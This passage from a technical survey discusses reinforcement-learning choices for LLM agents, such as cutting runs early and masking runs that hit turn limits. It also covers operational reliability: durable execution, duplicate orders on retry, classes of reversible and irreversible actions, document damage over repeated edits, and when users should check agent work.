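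The explanation about blame fits PPO best, because PPO estimates the chance of success at each step. GRPO and GSPO compare whole runs at the same task and give every token in a run the same advantage, yet the three largest gains came with them. With these two methods, cutting may help simply by penalizing wasted questions. A run that ends before the agent has answered presumably scores nothing, so an agent that makes an illogical guess loses its chance of a reward, even if it would have found the number later.

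These rules also rely on information that a working agent wouldn't have. The film rules compare the agent's estimate with the user's true preferences, which are available only to the training software. In the task of working out a user's taste, Zou and colleagues also tried a rule that doesn't use the true preferences and ends the run when the estimate stops changing much. The model scored between 44.3% and 50.7% with this rule, depending on the threshold, compared with 49.0% with the original rule and 42.0% without cuts.

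### Cutting too much

Some of the benefit came without precise detection. On the circuit task with PPO, ending runs at random with a 10% chance at each step raised the score from 61.7% to 69.0%, nearly half the gain from the real rule. But a 20% chance lowered it to 57.5%, and a 50% chance to 13.2%. At 50%, only about one run in a thousand would last ten steps, so the agent rarely saw how a full attempt ends.

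To check the harm from false alarms separately, Zou and colleagues ended some successful runs at the third turn. This lowered the advantage of the early actions, because it removed the later steps through which those actions had led to success.

An agent that seems lost may be about to recover. *BranPO* (2026) describes a search agent that had to answer a question about an Argentine governor. Its first results were mostly about the governor's time in Chile, so it suspected a mistake in the question, but it later corrected itself. A rule that ended runs at the first wrong belief would remove such recoveries, which are the kind of example DAgger is designed to collect. *BranPO* keeps whole runs and ignores only their redundant steps during training. When training included those steps, the agents searched more and more and training became less stable.

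Ignoring steps in this way is called masking. The steps still happen, but training doesn't make them more or less likely. *MRC-MMAgent* (2026) shows algebraically that masking part of a run generally changes the objective the model is trained on, unless the masked steps have, on average, no connection with how well the runs turned out.

### Runs that hit the limit

Training software must stop runs after some number of turns or tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that counting a run as a failure because it reached the limit punishes all its steps, including the correct ones. Many developers therefore mask the whole run. DeepSWE, a coding agent announced by Together AI, was trained this way with software called rLLM. According to the rLLM documentation, training masks runs that exceed the length or time limit.

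*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) warns against leaving the longest runs out of training. In those runs the agent was often stuck in a loop. If training ignores them, the agent is never penalized for looping and may do it more often. The paper gives no figures for this effect, but the team chose a penalty that grows with each step beyond a threshold. Their agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 11% to 39% over the whole of its training, but the penalty was only one part of that training.

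*SWE-Master* (2026) compares ways to handle unfinished attempts when training another coding agent. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of attempts ran out of turns or tokens, often because the agent kept writing and changing tests. Scoring these attempts as zero made the average reward fall until training collapsed. Masking them, as DeepSWE did, also led to collapse.

The researchers then tested the code that these attempts had left behind and found that 24.3% of them had already fixed the bug. About one attempt in twenty was therefore a correct fix that training either punished or ignored. Their solution was to submit whatever code existed when the limit was reached, and to give a correct fix half the normal reward:

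| How the run ended | Code correct | Code wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent submitted | 1 | 0 |
| The run hit a limit | 0.5 | 0 |

With this rule, the reward rose steadily. On SWE-bench Verified, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 57.8% to 61.4%. A loop that leaves wrong code still scores zero, so training still includes the negative examples that Golubev and colleagues wanted to keep.

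*ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains agents on scientific software, reports the opposite result. Without masking, the average reward rose from 0.34 to 0.57 and then collapsed to 0.08. With masking, it rose from 0.49 to 0.91. The two training runs started from different rewards, so something besides the masking may have differed. In the main training runs, which seem to have used masking, the agents did not learn to loop on at least two tasks. The share of attempts that hit the limit fell from 39.5% to 6.6% on one and from 34.1% to 23.8% on the other.

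*SWE-Master* attributes its disagreement with DeepSWE to harder training tasks and to a model that had already learned from many long runs, but doesn't test this. The limit itself may matter more. In *Part I* (2025), a study of written reasoning, masking helped substantially with a limit of 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 20,000, the masked answers were mostly unproductive, and the models learned to write longer answers. Masking keeps training from penalizing runs that reach the limit. Many of those runs are sound work cut short when the limit is low, but more of them are loops as the limit rises.

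A very low limit causes a different problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which many good attempts were long, so masking removed most of the data and left too few attempts at each task to compare. If six of eight attempts at a task hit the limit and the other two succeed, the two successes have the same score and the model learns nothing from them. Raising the limit fixed this.

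Another option is to mask only some of these runs. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) compared several rules for coding models. When every answer that hit the limit was masked, performance rose quickly and then fell. Masking only those that were not wrong and contained no repetition gave the best final results, and training still penalized loops. This rule is similar to *SWE-Master*'s because both depend on what the unfinished work contains.

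Developers can also set a lower turn limit in training than in use. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) trained agents to query databases whose structure they had to discover. A training limit of 10 turns worked better than 8, while 12 made the agents search too much and lowered their accuracy. The agent trained with a 10-turn limit did best when allowed 15 turns in use, so training on fairly short runs didn't stop it from benefiting from extra turns.

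### Choosing runs to imitate

Leaving runs out has different effects in imitation, where the model copies finished runs and isn't penalized for failing. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), about 35% of the recorded runs exceeded the training limit of 32,768 tokens. A small model trained only on the complete runs did better than one also trained on the long runs with their ends cut off, even though it had fewer examples. The shortened runs may have done harm because they don't show how the agent finishes.

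Longer runs can still be better training examples. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared two training sets of about 145 million tokens each, one with 9,859 runs of at least five turns and the other with 14,470 runs chosen at random. The model trained on the longer runs scored 3.5 points higher on average across three tests, and 5.4 points higher on a set of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A developer who drops every run above a token limit may therefore lose some of the best examples, and raising the limit would keep them whole.

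Golubev and colleagues used a narrower cut before they began reinforcement learning. They collected 6,548 successful runs and masked only the turns in which the agent had sent a badly formatted command, so the model wasn't trained to repeat those mistakes. It could still read the faulty command and the error message, and it learned how to recover from the correct turn that followed. Imitating these runs raised the success rate from 11% to 20%, but the researchers didn't test how much of the gain came from the masking.

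## Mistakes and actions that outlast the run

Stopping an agent at work doesn't undo the orders it has placed or the files it has changed, whereas cutting a bad ending out of training data leaves nothing behind. A restarted agent can place the same order twice, and a damaged document can go through many more edits before anyone notices. Operators therefore need to check irreversible actions before the agent takes them, keep earlier versions of the work, and record what other people and systems have already received.

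### A purchasing agent that waits for weeks

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. When a part runs low, the agent compares suppliers' quotes and picks one. Once the procurement manager approves the price, the agent orders the part and tracks the delivery. The approval may take two days and the delivery three weeks. The agent spends most of that time waiting, and its process may crash or restart before the part arrives.

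Durable execution is a way of building software so that a run can survive a crash. The system stores the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program starts again from the beginning, but at each completed step it reads the stored result instead of repeating the step. If the crash came just after the manager's approval, the program reads the quotes and the approval from the record, then places the order.

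Anything outside the record is lost when a run restarts. On the platform described in Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, stored data and scheduled tasks survive a restart, but variables in memory and requests still waiting for a reply do not. Thoughtworks' *Ignoring durability in agent workflows* (2026) accepts that some short tasks can do without protection against such losses, but not complex work that runs for days or weeks.

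### When the reply is lost

Suppose the agent sends the order, the supplier accepts it, and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The record shows no result for that step. As Akka's *How do you retry an agent step without repeating its side effect?* points out, a lost response looks the same whether the request went through or never arrived.

By default, the durable-execution software from Amazon Web Services (AWS) reruns an interrupted step, so the supplier may receive two orders. A developer can instead limit a step to one attempt, which AWS recommends for actions such as charging a card. The supplier then never gets a second order but may not have received the first, so someone has to check whether it arrived.

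The agent can avoid this choice by attaching a unique code, called a request identifier, to the order. The supplier's system records the codes it has processed. If the same code arrives again, the system returns the original confirmation instead of creating a new order. This works only if the supplier supports request identifiers and the agent uses the same code when it retries.

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends computing the code from the operation's inputs. tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) recommends using the step's position in the workflow instead, because identical requests can be separate purchases. If the manufacturer orders 500 bolts in March and 500 more in April, a code based only on the item and quantity would make the supplier ignore the April order.

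The post also recommends a ledger that the agent's software checks before each action. But if the crash comes between sending the order and recording the result, the ledger shows the order as pending, and the agent still has to ask the supplier or rely on the code.

A service can prevent duplicate transactions by rejecting codes it has already seen, but this fails if the language model writes a new code for the same transaction. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money at a simulated bank that rejected repeated codes, then restored the agent to a checkpoint before the transfer. The model wrote a new code each time, so the bank paid twice in all ten trials. In ten trials without a restore, it never paid twice. Ten trials with one model don't show how often this happens in practice. Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that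 guaranteed a tool call would take effect exactly once. Users had reported repeated emails and card charges.

An operator who cuts a run back on purpose creates the same situation. If the operator returns the purchasing agent to a step before the order, the agent has no memory of ordering and will probably order again.

The record of outside actions therefore has to stay intact when the operator cuts the history. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping this record outside the agent and having a second model compare each new request with earlier ones. If only the code or the time differs, the software would return the earlier result. If the recipient differs, it would block the request until someone confirms that the change is deliberate. They had not yet built this system, and they note that the second model could misjudge a request.

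### Resuming correctly from an outdated record

Durable execution restores the state the program recorded before the crash, which may be out of date. If the supplier raised its price while the agent was down, the stored approval is for the old price. If the model chose the wrong part before the crash, the program reads that choice from the record and continues with it.

The model can also misread a complete record. Saboo and Dong (2026), who work at Google, warn in *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* that after a pause of several days, a model with a long conversation history often "remembers" approvals that nobody gave, or skips steps it assumes are finished. They give no figures for how often this happens. Their solution is to store the status of each step separately from the conversation, so that the software can look up whether the manager has approved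 the price.

*MemTX* (2026) adds a gate before irreversible actions. For example, an agent can't issue a refund while its belief that the customer qualifies is still provisional. A similar gate for the purchasing agent could fetch the current price just before ordering and compare it with the price the manager approved.

### What can be taken back

Database researchers faced a similar problem with long transactions. *POLAR* (2026) traces the usual remedy to Garcia-Molina and Salem, who proposed the saga in 1987. Each step in a saga has a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the system runs these actions in reverse order. Cancelling an order compensates for placing it but doesn't restore the earlier situation exactly, because the supplier may charge a fee and has already seen the order.

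Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes. The last column applies them to purchasing.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a quote |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved state that no outsider has seen change | Editing a private draft order |
| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Placing an order that can be cancelled for a fixed fee |
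| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access to the purchasing system |
| Irreversible | Nothing is enough | Sending one supplier's confidential quote to another |

They applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 31 restorable, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover and 115 irreversible. The labels are drafts made with AI help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 of the other 73 were stricter than the draft. More than half of the tools that change something may therefore have irreversible effects, but the share depends on what counts as an outside effect.

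Even a reversible change can be hard to undo if other people keep working after it. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased a paragraph that someone had added after the agent's edit. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the new paragraph, but when both edits changed the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict. In Git, when a colleague had committed after the agent, undoing the most recent commit removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's.

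Few agent systems attempt any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some kind of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and most of those don't undo outside effects.

### Documents damaged over many edits

A mistaken order usually comes to light when the goods or the invoice arrive, but a mistake in a document may never be noticed. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how such mistakes build up when a user gives a model one edit after another without checking the results.

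The researchers collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography, and wrote pairs of edits in which the second reverses the first. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in order of date. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger. Each test chained ten pairs, or 20 edits.

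Software for each field then compared the result with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing the amount to 800 g lowers it. The table shows average scores for six of the 19 models. A score of 100 means nothing was lost.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
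| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The 19 models lost about 50 points on average. Most models could edit Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 or more in only 11 of the 52 fields. After 100 edits, GPT-5.4's average had fallen to 58.7. None of these models is current, and newer ones probably do better, since GPT-5.4 came out only 16 months after the version of GPT-4o in the study.

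The errors carried over from one edit to the next through the document. Self-conditioning can't explain the damage, because each edit took place in a new session and the model never saw its earlier turns. MAKER also starts each step fresh, but it takes a vote on each answer before passing it on, while nothing in this experiment checked the document between edits.

Longer documents degraded more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Giving four of the models tools for running code and editing files lowered their final scores by an average of six points. The models often rewrote files by hand instead of changing them with code, and the tool calls gave them more text to read.

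The test is harsher than most office work because many of its edits reorganise the whole document, which Laban and colleagues found harder than local changes. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls it a stress test and says that working products can reduce the damage with checks between steps and specialised tools, but doesn't say by how much.

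### Finding the last sound version

A few large losses caused most of the damage. Laban and colleagues found that pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for about four fifths of it. Going back to the version just before such a loss would therefore recover most of what was missing, but only if that version could be identified.

Rolling a run back by a fixed number of steps usually isn't enough. With GPT-5.4, 55.2% of documents had suffered a large loss by the twentieth edit, and 42.5% had already suffered one by the tenth. Discarding the last ten edits would therefore leave about three quarters of the damaged documents still damaged.

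The researchers could locate each loss because the document was supposed to return to its original form. In ordinary work a document is supposed to change, so comparing it with an old version shows the intended edits along with the damage. The stronger models also tended to alter content instead of deleting it, so a ledger can have the right number of entries and still contain wrong amounts.

Saved versions help once someone has noticed a particular error. With 20 versions, they can find where the error entered in at most five checks by starting with the middle version and halving the range each time. This finds only that error, and later edits may depend on it. Someone still has to decide which version is right, as with the saved versions of a coding agent's patch. If nobody has checked the document since the start, only the original is known to be sound, and going back to it means repeating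 all 20 edits with the same risk of damage.

### The price of checking

Checking more often leaves less work to repeat, but takes up people's time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat this as a scheduling problem. If a check finds something wrong, the user returns to the last step they verified, inspects the following steps one by one until they find the first error, and corrects it. The agent then redoes everything from there. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to choose the checks that minimise the expected total time.

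Suppose a task has 100 steps with a 1% chance of error at each, a check takes 30 seconds, inspecting a past step takes 5 seconds, and redoing a step takes 10. Under their model, evenly spaced checks give these expected times for checking, inspecting and redoing:

| When the user checks | Extra time |
| --- | --- |
| After every step | 51 minutes |
| Every 10 steps | 7 minutes |
| Every 20 steps | 6 minutes |
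| Every 50 steps | 8 minutes |
| Only at the end | 13 minutes |

The exact spacing of checks matters little as long as they are neither very close together nor very far apart. Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people supervising simulated agents. It cut the time to complete a task by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it.

People miss some errors, although the model assumes they notice every one. In a small preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The model also assumes that the agent can redo any step. When a step can't be undone, a later check can't repair it, so the user has to check before that step, even if they have only just finished another check.

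The number of approval requests depends on how many actions the operator treats as final. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs, mostly simulated customer service and office work, with a rule requiring approval before any action classed as compensable or worse. The rule would have produced 1,904 requests, about 1.6 per run, slightly more than the 1,895 from a simple rule requiring approval before every change. Saving a copy of each private file before the agent added to it would have removed only one of the 1,904 requests. Requiring approval only before the most serious actions would have reduced the total to 1,087, still almost one per run.
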